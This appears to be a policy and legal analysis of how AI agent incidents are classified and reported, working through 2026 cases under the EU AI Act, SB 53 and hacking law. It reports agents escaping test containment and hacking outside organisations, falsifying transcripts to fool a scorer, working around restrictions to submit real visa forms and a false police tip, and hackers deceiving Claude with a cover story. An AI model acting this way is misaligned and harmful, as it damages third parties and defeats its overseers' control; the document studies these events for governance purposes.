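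The databases also divide events differently. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Hugging Face, three for Anthropic's July disclosure, another for the case Anthropic added in September, and one for all 19 actions that AISI reported. The OECD monitor sometimes combines events involving different developers. Its entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

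### One standard or several

These differences matter most when people use the databases to judge whether AI incidents are getting worse. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a count by the AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory found over 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June.

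*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* explains why such a rise is hard to interpret. A raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful incidents per use × share that someone reports.

If people used agents 50% more in July, and publicity about Hugging Face raised the share of incidents reported by a third, the number of reported incidents would double (1.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2) with no change in how agents behaved. These figures are invented, but neither increase would be surprising that July.

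The framework draws on epidemiology. An analyst first defines the question, then estimates the trends in harm and in use separately, with a confidence level that reflects the data. The analyst then assigns one of five categories: escalating, mitigating, concentrating, receding or unclassifiable. The last may be the most valuable, because it lets an analyst avoid reporting a trend that the data cannot support.

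The strongest argument for a single standard is that this kind of analysis needs a consistent definition of an incident. Nobody can combine the totals of two databases if only one of them counts near misses. A shared standard would also make it harder for a company to pick the scheme that gives its incident the mildest label.

The argument for keeping several schemes is that they serve different purposes. Hoffmann's mechanisms help someone decide what to fix, the MIT tracker's grades help someone find the worst harms, and the loss-of-control levels are meant to give early warning. The AI Incident Database hosts competing schemes on the assumption, as Sidhu and colleagues summarize it, that "reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently". Schemes also become outdated as technology changes, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that one based on the methods of a decade ago would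 now put most incidents under "other". Because a language model can reclassify thousands of old reports at little expense, a database can now adopt a new scheme without abandoning its old data.

Sidhu and colleagues propose reconciling the definitions, because legal duties depend on them, but letting the taxonomies coexist. They also offer monitoring guidelines and a report template. This compromise seems right for most fields. The intent field is harder because it looks descriptive but assigns blame, and a reader who sees "intentional" is unlikely to look up whose expectation the word refers to.

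Databases would do better to standardise the facts behind an intent label, such as the agent's instructions and limits, and then each apply their own label. The label should also show how certain the classification is. Another scheme in the AI Incident Database already does this for technical causes, marking each one as "known" or "potential". The first OECD entry on Hugging Face could then have read "misuse (potential)", and an editor could have removed the word once the reasoning traces came out.

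## What each label sets in motion in law and government

A database can mark a label as "potential" and correct it later, but a company may have only days to decide whether the law requires it to report an incident. Most reporting laws depend on how much harm an AI system did, while the criminal law on hacking depends on what a person knew and intended. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can fall outside both, because it may have done too little harm to require a report and involved no person with the knowledge and intent needed for a crime.

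| Rule | What triggers it | Whether intent matters | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | No | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | No | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Only where a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
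| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed | Only to rule out instructions from the operator or an attacker | None, because the guidance is voluntary |

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms. Sidhu and colleagues quote the list:

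- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses do not trigger the duty, and no one's state of mind affects it. The same harm would trigger the same duty whether a malicious outsider, a careless engineer or an agent that ignored its instructions caused it.

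Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the duty is meant to give authorities early warning and to make providers accountable. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, providers must report harm even if the system caused it only indirectly, for example when a doctor acts on its wrong medical analysis. By the same logic, an agent's false statement that data was beyond recovery could count as a cause of the loss, even if a person then decided not to try to recover it.

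On a plain reading, Article 73 already applies, but the duty has little to apply to before December 2027. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus left unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the delay in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not appear to cover it, but the delayed sections include the rules that make a system high-risk.

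A coding assistant or a model in a security test would not normally be high-risk. The relevant duty for OpenAI and Anthropic is in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Under the Code's Commitment 9, developers promise to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. The Code also gives them five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, which is not one of the four harms in the Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines count such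 breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues also quote:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
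2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone;
4. deception by a frontier model that undermines its own developer's controls or monitoring and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The fourth clause sensibly excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception, since developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests.

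"Loss of control" is much narrower here than in ordinary speech. An agent could escape its developer's systems and break into other companies for months, and the third clause would still not apply unless someone was hurt. The second clause has an even higher threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies the deception clause as the only trigger in either SB 53 or the EU Act that clearly applies without confirmed harm.

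Developers must report qualifying incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident and set a 72-hour deadline. An earlier version of the New York law would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

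### Testing the Hugging Face intrusion

| Clause | Does the intrusion meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU (a), death or serious harm to health | No | No known injury |
| EU (b), critical infrastructure | Very unlikely | The disruption was not irreversible |
| EU (c), fundamental rights | Possibly | Depends on whether the agents reached personal data |
| EU (d), property or environment | Possibly | Depends on what counts as serious harm to property |
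| SB 53 (1), model weights | No | No known injury |
| SB 53 (2), catastrophic risk | No | Damage nowhere near the threshold |
| SB 53 (3), loss of control | No | No known injury |
| SB 53 (4), deception | Arguable | Depends on the meaning of monitoring, evaluation and catastrophic risk |

The OECD monitor classed the intrusion as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but the EU clause is much harder to meet because it requires the disruption to be irreversible. Even if a site that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face ended the disruption by cutting off the agents' access and replacing credentials.

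Whether the property clause applies depends on what counts as harm. Copying four private code repositories left the originals in place, but Hugging Face lost exclusive control of the code and had to pay for the clean-up. The rights clause is even harder to apply. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so exposure of users' personal data might be enough to meet the clause. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer can't apply it without first working out every relevant obligation and what would breach each one.

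Legal commentators disagree about whether the definition would cover the intrusion. Fischer and Presta say it arguably would not. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the test at all. The Act exempts models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption is still in the text. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say the exemption covers testing. The argument is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not build only for research. It is stronger for the other model, which Faegre Drinker (2026) describe as unreleased and which powered most of the agents in the attack.

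A neighbouring paragraph of the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a closed test, but its agents reached the real internet. The Act does not clearly rule out that a developer whose containment failed would have fewer duties than one that deliberately tested in real-world conditions, though that would be an odd result.

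In California, only the deception clause could realistically apply. The agents that put false entries in their transcripts meant to fool an automatic scorer, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to evade. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents did not subvert monitoring because there was none to subvert. An opponent would reply that the agents also broke out of a controlled environment and falsified records their developer might later rely on.

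The exclusion for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI much. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but it was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not deception of OpenAI. Whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. About 700 agents cooperated to take over another company's servers, which suggests that it did, but they were looking for clues about a test and physically endangered nobody. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. That seems right, though the claim would be too strong without "clearly".

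This clause is also the only part of these reporting laws where evidence of what an agent knew could easily affect whether an incident must be reported, because a false entry is hard to call deceptive if the agent believed it.

### Deadlines and evidence

OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. The evidence from the agents' reasoning came out only on 26 August, after both dates. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its own July label.

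A first legal report will therefore usually contain a provisional label. This is a reason to require facts in the first report and leave the label until later, rather than extend the deadline, because other companies may need a warning before anyone understands the agents' motives.

When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts on discovery would cover only the last part of that delay, and it would give developers with poor monitoring more time after an incident to report it.

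### What hacking offences require

Fischer and Presta explain that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access. The resulting damage does not always have to be intentional. Someone who intentionally enters a system without authorisation commits an offence if they recklessly damage it, or if they cause damage and loss without even being reckless.

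The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. Under section 1, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 covers impairing a computer's operation. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into programs, but those programs were targets inside OpenAI's own test, where the access was authorised. No published evidence shows that anyone at the company intended access to Hugging Face or knew about it while it was happening. Without such evidence, the intrusion fits none of these offences, even if the decision to continue testing after the June alert was negligent or reckless. For the act of access, both countries require a higher level of intent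 than recklessness about whether agents might escape.

Prosecutors might argue that the company knew because its agents did, since one agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to corporations, but extending that doctrine to software would be a large step. Prosecutors would have a more promising argument if staff knew. If an engineer had seen the agents inside Hugging Face and deliberately sent them further, the case would look much more like ordinary hacking.

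The result is also different when an outsider plants instructions for an agent to follow. That person intends the access, knows it is unauthorised and uses the agent as a tool. The same commands on the same server can therefore be evidence of a serious crime or of no crime, depending on where the instructions came from.

Victims can still sue for negligence, which requires no intent, so Fischer and Presta are too broad in writing that companies mostly "bear no responsibility" when their agents break out and hack. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards suit this situation. The gap in liability is in criminal law, and it has some justification, because prison is a harsh response to an event that an engineer failed to foresee. But because of that gap, calling an incident an "attack" when only the technique was hostile suggests a crime that prosecutors may be unable to charge anyone with.

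### How European officials responded

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the Office. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had "hacked" outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had volunteered documents that the Office judged insufficient.

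According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. None of these questions depends on whether the agents meant any harm.

The incidents clearly prompted some of those questions, but they may not have prompted the requests as a whole. The Office sent the requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world just after the new powers began, and it would probably have written to these companies anyway.

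The EU AI Office has so far used only its weaker powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the stronger ones, including obtaining access to a model, requiring corrective measures and, in serious cases, asking a provider to withdraw it. An open letter that Uuk describes called the events "loss-of-control incidents" and urged the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Nothing yet suggests that this label has influenced the Office.

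The legal label has had a more visible effect on formal reporting. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers another case, the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. According to the headline, EU rules required one, although the article describes the law as unclear about how severe an incident must be. Until that is clarified, the company is the first to decide whether its own incident is serious.

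### How American officials responded

Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and they give two examples of what happens without one. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

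Hoefer's account of events in Washington in October begins with Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, the force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer says this very broad description also covers jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

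The following day, NIST, NSA and CISA published a much more precise definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Prompt injection does not count as the primary cause, because an adversary gave the instruction.

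The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or its information. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. The visa applications were only a control incident because nobody's systems were compromised.

A control incident resembles misbehaviour, but its definition does not depend on what the agent knew. OpenClaw plausibly caused a control incident when it purged emails after losing the instruction to wait, because it broke an explicit limit. Under the working definitions, the same event is probably an accident. A definition that doesn't depend on the agent's knowledge is useful for an early response, because the operator can apply it before anyone has read the reasoning traces.

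The definition of a control incident also doesn't require an outside victim. OpenAI's agents began taking over its internal software service on 26 June, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and that takeover would have counted as a control incident. The guidance calls for developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Nobody can know whether following the guidance would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face.

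The guidance came only about a week after the visa applications were disclosed, which is little time to write ten detailed practices, so its date is weak evidence that the disclosure prompted it. NIST had also started work on the subject earlier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, before the summer's disclosures. The meeting followed a federal directive from 2025. The summer's disclosures may still have influenced the guidance's focus on training and evaluation.

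In Congress, the events have come up mainly as a cybersecurity problem. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) told two House Oversight subcommittees about three recent cyber incidents and an outage under the heading "AI-enabled cyber risk". That phrase fits a person who attacks with AI better than an agent that attacks on its own, though it was a witness's wording, not a finding by Congress. Another description appeared in July. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* cites experts who saw the Hugging Face case as both a loss of control and a cyberattack, and mentions US lawmakers' proposals for a switch to shut down dangerous models.

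A shutdown switch is an obvious remedy for loss of control, and faster sharing of information about vulnerabilities is an obvious remedy for cyberattacks. The label may determine the remedy, or lawmakers may choose the label to suit a remedy they already prefer. The public record does not show which came first. The definite effects of a label are those written into rules, such as the exclusion of prompt injection from control incidents.

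### Escalating before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding which incidents need international coordination. It uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three groups: escalate, alert or discard. The third criterion matters most here. It requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, for three kinds of event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control.

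The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues think such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer might notice that someone has stolen a model's weights but not see what the thief does with them.

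They tested the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The case they list under loss of control, involving "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent, led only to an alert. Evidently, an agent can act against its developer's wishes without the developer having lost control in the third criterion's sense.

The Hugging Face intrusion raises the same difficulty. For several days OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, which looks like a loss of control, but it could have stopped the test at any time had it understood what was happening. If "loss of developer control" includes not knowing what the agents are doing, the intrusion warrants escalation. If it means being unable to stop them, the intrusion would have to qualify by severity, which is doubtful, and might lead only to an alert. A threshold without a harm requirement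 still needs a definition of control, and that definition should cover a developer that could have intervened but did not know it had to.

Another of their criteria groups incidents that share a cause. Under SB 53 and the EU Act, the summer's intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are separate events, each of which may be too small to report. Together they show agents from two developers leaving security tests and attacking strangers. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents. Those rules also use measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a cost of €100,000 or a duration of more than 24 hours. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, so they would have passed the 24-hour threshold regardless of intent.

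Lower thresholds would bring in more reports, but companies also need a reason to be candid. Hoefer points out that a report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations an incentive not to report.

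Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems successfully serve both learning and accountability. They suggest using separate systems. US aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its formal rules. For AI agents, a voluntary channel could collect near misses and early accounts of what an agent seemed to know, while a mandatory one could collect facts about harm. A developer could then write "the agent appears to have recognised the limit" in its first report without waiting for its lawyers to decide what the developer would be admitting.

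## Classifying three incidents from start to finish

A first report can be provisional only if its form has room for what nobody knows yet. The form below records each judgement in its own field, so an investigator can correct one without changing the others. Nearly every field comes from an existing scheme, but no organisation uses the combined form, and nobody has tested whether two people would fill it in the same way.

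| Field | What goes in it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, with separate dates for occurrence, detection and notification | Ezell and colleagues' list of records; the Agent Incident Registry's entry for how an event came to light |
| Parties | Outsiders, users, deployer, developer, agent and anyone affected | The AI Incident Database's developer, deployer and harmed parties, with outsiders and users added |
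| Each party's state of mind | The rung on the intent ladder, the evidence and a confidence level | The Model Penal Code; confidence words adapted from the WHO-UMC system for drug reactions |
| Actual severity | The highest grade of harm, and how many parties suffered it | The cancer grades |
| Potential severity | What stopped the event, and what would probably have followed otherwise | CSETv0's near-miss field; the OECD's hazards |
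| Cause | Features of the agent, circumstances of the task, errors in handling it | Ezell and colleagues |
| Summary label | Accident, misbehaviour or attack, and who meant an attack | The working definitions; Hoffmann's mechanisms |
| Last revision | The date and what changed | Drug-safety reporting, where new information can start a new deadline |

A state of mind is "established" if the evidence leaves no serious alternative, "probable" if an alternative remains but fits less well, and "possible" if the facts merely allow it. If the evidence doesn't favour any state of mind, the entry is "not established". Any CVSS score goes under cause, beside the weakness it rates.

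### The visa forms

The 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website came from a test in which a Claude model's practice form failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action. The others are running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, bypassing a token or fee that restricted some data, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

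No published account mentions a planted instruction, and the people running the test wanted practice forms, not real applications. The remaining candidates are the agent and Anthropic.

Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The word describes what the agent did without establishing what it knew. But Fortune also reports that the model submitted forms instead of stopping before submission, which suggests that its instructions ruled submission out. A temporary clerk told to practise on a dummy form would plainly exceed those orders by filing real applications when the dummy broke.

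The incident is therefore probably misbehaviour, and negligence is the lowest level that fits. Recklessness would require evidence that the agent noticed it was on a live site and saw the risk. A more confident classification would require the prompt and the reasoning trace, but Anthropic says it gave less detail than usual to protect the organisations involved. If the prompt asked only for a completed visa form, "accident" might be the better label.

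Anthropic's own state of mind is harder to judge. On 30 July it disclosed that its agents had broken into real organisations during tests, and 19 of the 20 applications came after that. The disclosure was about security exercises, so it does not show that staff foresaw false visa applications. But a careful organisation might then have asked which of its other tests could reach live websites, so negligence is possible.

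Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, reports that the company looked beyond the original incidents and searched recent evaluations of unreleased models for escapes from test environments and for faulty settings. It found no compromise of an outside system among the evaluations run in its standard test environments. That finding can be true and the search can still miss the visa forms, because looking for break-ins is a poor way to find an agent that misuses a public form. The State Department's website accepted the visa forms as it would have accepted anyone's.

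Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier. That seems fair for the visa forms. Even if a consular officer had opened one, it would probably have wasted only some time.

### The false police tip

Another case from the same disclosure would need a different record. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

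The instructions are stronger evidence of human negligence here than in the visa case. The visa agent had a practice form and left it, whereas Anthropic sent Haiku 4.5 to act on real pages that nobody had chosen with care. Some randomly selected pages were bound to accept submissions with consequences, so negligence by Anthropic is probable. Misbehaviour by the agent is also probable, since the page concerned a real killing and a false tip about one is obviously harmful, but this judgement is less certain than in the visa case.

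The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The delay did no known damage, but only because the tip had gone to spam. If it had reached a detective, the police could have followed a false lead for weeks while the only organisation able to correct them did not know about the tip. Late detection therefore raises the tip's potential severity. It may also have led to more visa applications, because somebody who noticed the one in May could have prevented the 19 in August.

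Hoefer observes that such a case involves at least three timelines. If the event field holds only one date, a reader cannot tell whether the organisation missed the event for two months or knew about it and kept quiet.

### The UK institute's test

In the most serious run in AISI's July test, Mythos 5 used a hostile technique, trying to get malicious code into a public software project, but no hostile person was involved. AISI had asked its agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and nobody had asked them to deceive a stranger.

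Two organisations need an entry. For AISI, negligence is possible. It concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI says such settings were common practice, and under Reason's substitution test another evaluator would probably have done the same. But OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, four days before AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. That left little time to redesign an evaluation, but it may have been enough to pause one.

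Negligence by Anthropic, as the developer, is possible too, given the training choice for Mythos 5 that it now calls a mistake.

Recklessness is probable on the agent's part. It kept attacking in replays where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also quote reasoning in which Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion, told itself to be careful, and then decided that the setting was "presumably staged". That is close to the legal idea of seeing a risk and taking it anyway. The entry should not yet read "established", because AISI investigated its own test and METR's outside review is still to come.

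AISI's faulty prompt belongs under cause, but it cannot be the whole cause, because AISI found that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI (2026) wrote in October that the event caused no real-world harm but was "still a serious incident". Both claims are defensible if the first refers to actual harm and the second to potential harm. The actual harm was limited to the clean-up, in which AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. The potential harm was much greater. A maintainer refused the code, which could otherwise have reached everyone who installed the project. That spread was plausible, given that 15 outside systems had run the package Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's own test. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment.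 AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance and not a technical barrier.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage, which it had noticed in mid-September. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets. According to Anthropic's report, Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

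"Attack" is the right label, however much of the work Claude did, because the hackers' purpose is established. They picked the victims and told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, a lie they would hardly have needed if they had expected an honest request to work.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not publish technical indicators that outsiders could use to check this. A careful record would therefore list the hackers' intent as "purpose, established" and the claim about who employed them as "probable".

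The agent's intent is harder to classify. The cover story counts in its favour, although the range of targets might have given it reason to doubt that story. Anthropic did not publish replays like those it later ran on Mythos 5, so the agent's state of mind is not established. There is also not enough evidence to say that Anthropic was negligent.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the summary label, because an investigator can call the campaign an attack without deciding what Claude understood. In AISI's case, the label does depend on what the agent understood.

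### The completed records

| Field | Visa forms | AISI test | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 20 incomplete applications on a live site, May and August 2026; disclosed 9 October | Malicious code offered to a public project, late July 2026; detected 28 July | Intrusions at a few of about 30 targets; detected mid-September 2025 |
| Parties | Anthropic (developer and deployer), agent, State Department | Anthropic (developer), AISI (deployer), agent, maintainer, GitHub and its users | Hackers (users), Anthropic (developer and deployer), agent, targets |
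| Users and outsiders | No hostile person found | No hostile person found | Purpose, established |
| Organisations | Negligence, possible | AISI and Anthropic: negligence, possible | Not established |
| Agent | At least negligence, probable | Recklessness, probable | Not established |
| Actual severity | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 for organisations entered, provisional |
| Potential severity | Low; some wasted staff time | High; only human caution stopped the code | High; government agencies among the targets |
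| Cause | Broken practice form, live web access, persistence | Open internet access, sometimes a faulty prompt, a habit of explaining away evidence | People who deceived the agent |
| Summary label | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour by a hostile technique | Attack, meant by the users |
| Last revision | October 2026; first version | 23 October 2026; replays added | November 2025; first version |

The severity grades adapt the general wording of the cancer criteria. The espionage grade is provisional because Anthropic's report gives little idea of how much the hackers took.

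### Results from the existing schemes

The next table applies the published wording of four approaches to the same facts. The results are not official findings from the bodies that run these approaches. Medicine has two rows because its severity grades and its index of medication errors measure different things.

| Scheme | Visa forms | AISI test | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | No flaw to score, or 5.3 if false entries count as damage | No flaw to score, or 8.8 for the one the agent tried to create | A separate score for each flaw the hackers used |
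| Cancer-style grade | 1 | 2 | 3, provisional |
| Medication-error index | D | D | Does not apply |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; intentional or unintentional; timing debatable | AI; intentional or unintentional; timing debatable | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard, possibly serious | Incident, possibly serious |

Unlike the other schemes, CVSS rates weaknesses in software, and the State Department's form accepted applications, as it was designed to. An analyst who insisted on a score could argue that anyone on the internet can put false entries into the system. That would be a low loss of integrity with no loss of confidentiality or availability (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N), which gives a score of 5.3.

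In AISI's case, the flaw existed only in the code the maintainer refused. If that code would have given an attacker full control of any computer whose owner installed it, the flaw's CVSS base score would be 8.8 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H). This score describes the potential severity quite well, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of harm done. CVSS has no overall score for the espionage campaign, the one clear attack of the three, and Anthropic's report does not identify the flaws well enough for outsiders to score them.

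The cancer-style grade and the OECD scheme classify AISI's test differently because they set different minimums for harm. Deleting fake accounts and warning users is a minor remedy, which is enough for grade 2. It is not clearly one of the harms in the OECD's definition, so the event remains a hazard under that scheme. Whether the hazard is serious depends on how many people rely on the project.

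The visa forms and the malicious code both fall into category D on the medication-error index, because both reached someone outside the test and somebody had to make sure that no harm followed. The two cases differ mainly in potential severity. The proposed record needs a separate field for this, because the index is based only on what happened to the patient. The index does not apply to the espionage campaign because the hackers acted deliberately, and a hospital would not file a deliberate poisoning as a medication error.

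Only the MIT taxonomy has a field for intent, and for two of the three cases the answer depends on whose expectations count. The visa agent meant to submit a form, although Anthropic did not intend it to. Mythos 5 meant to get its code accepted, which AISI did not intend. For the espionage campaign, it doesn't matter whose expectations count, because the people and the AI they used were working towards the same end. However, a coder who took "main cause" to mean whoever did most of the work might record the cause as AI instead of human.

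Timing is hard to classify for a different reason. The taxonomy distinguishes harm that arose before deployment from harm that arose after it, and a test can fit both categories. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the false tip, but it was working on an internal assignment. AISI tested Mythos 5 in a configuration that no customer could buy.

The visa filings look like a control incident under the US agencies' October guidance but a hazard under the OECD's definition. Hoefer notes that the guidance reserves "near-miss" for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A record that uses "near miss" should therefore specify whether it means that nobody was hurt or that no control incident occurred.

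### Errors that show up in a record

A classifier who judges intent by outcome will tend to cite damage, or its absence, in the state-of-mind field, as in "The department processed no applications, so this was a harmless slip." One way to check for this is to cover the severity fields and see whether any evidence about the agent remains. Good or bad luck can mislead a classifier. For example, the maintainer's refusal is not evidence of what Mythos 5 knew when it sent the code.

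The agent's own account is easy to overvalue because it is often the most detailed text available. The warning sign is an entry, like Anthropic's July label, whose only evidence is a quotation in which the agent excuses itself.

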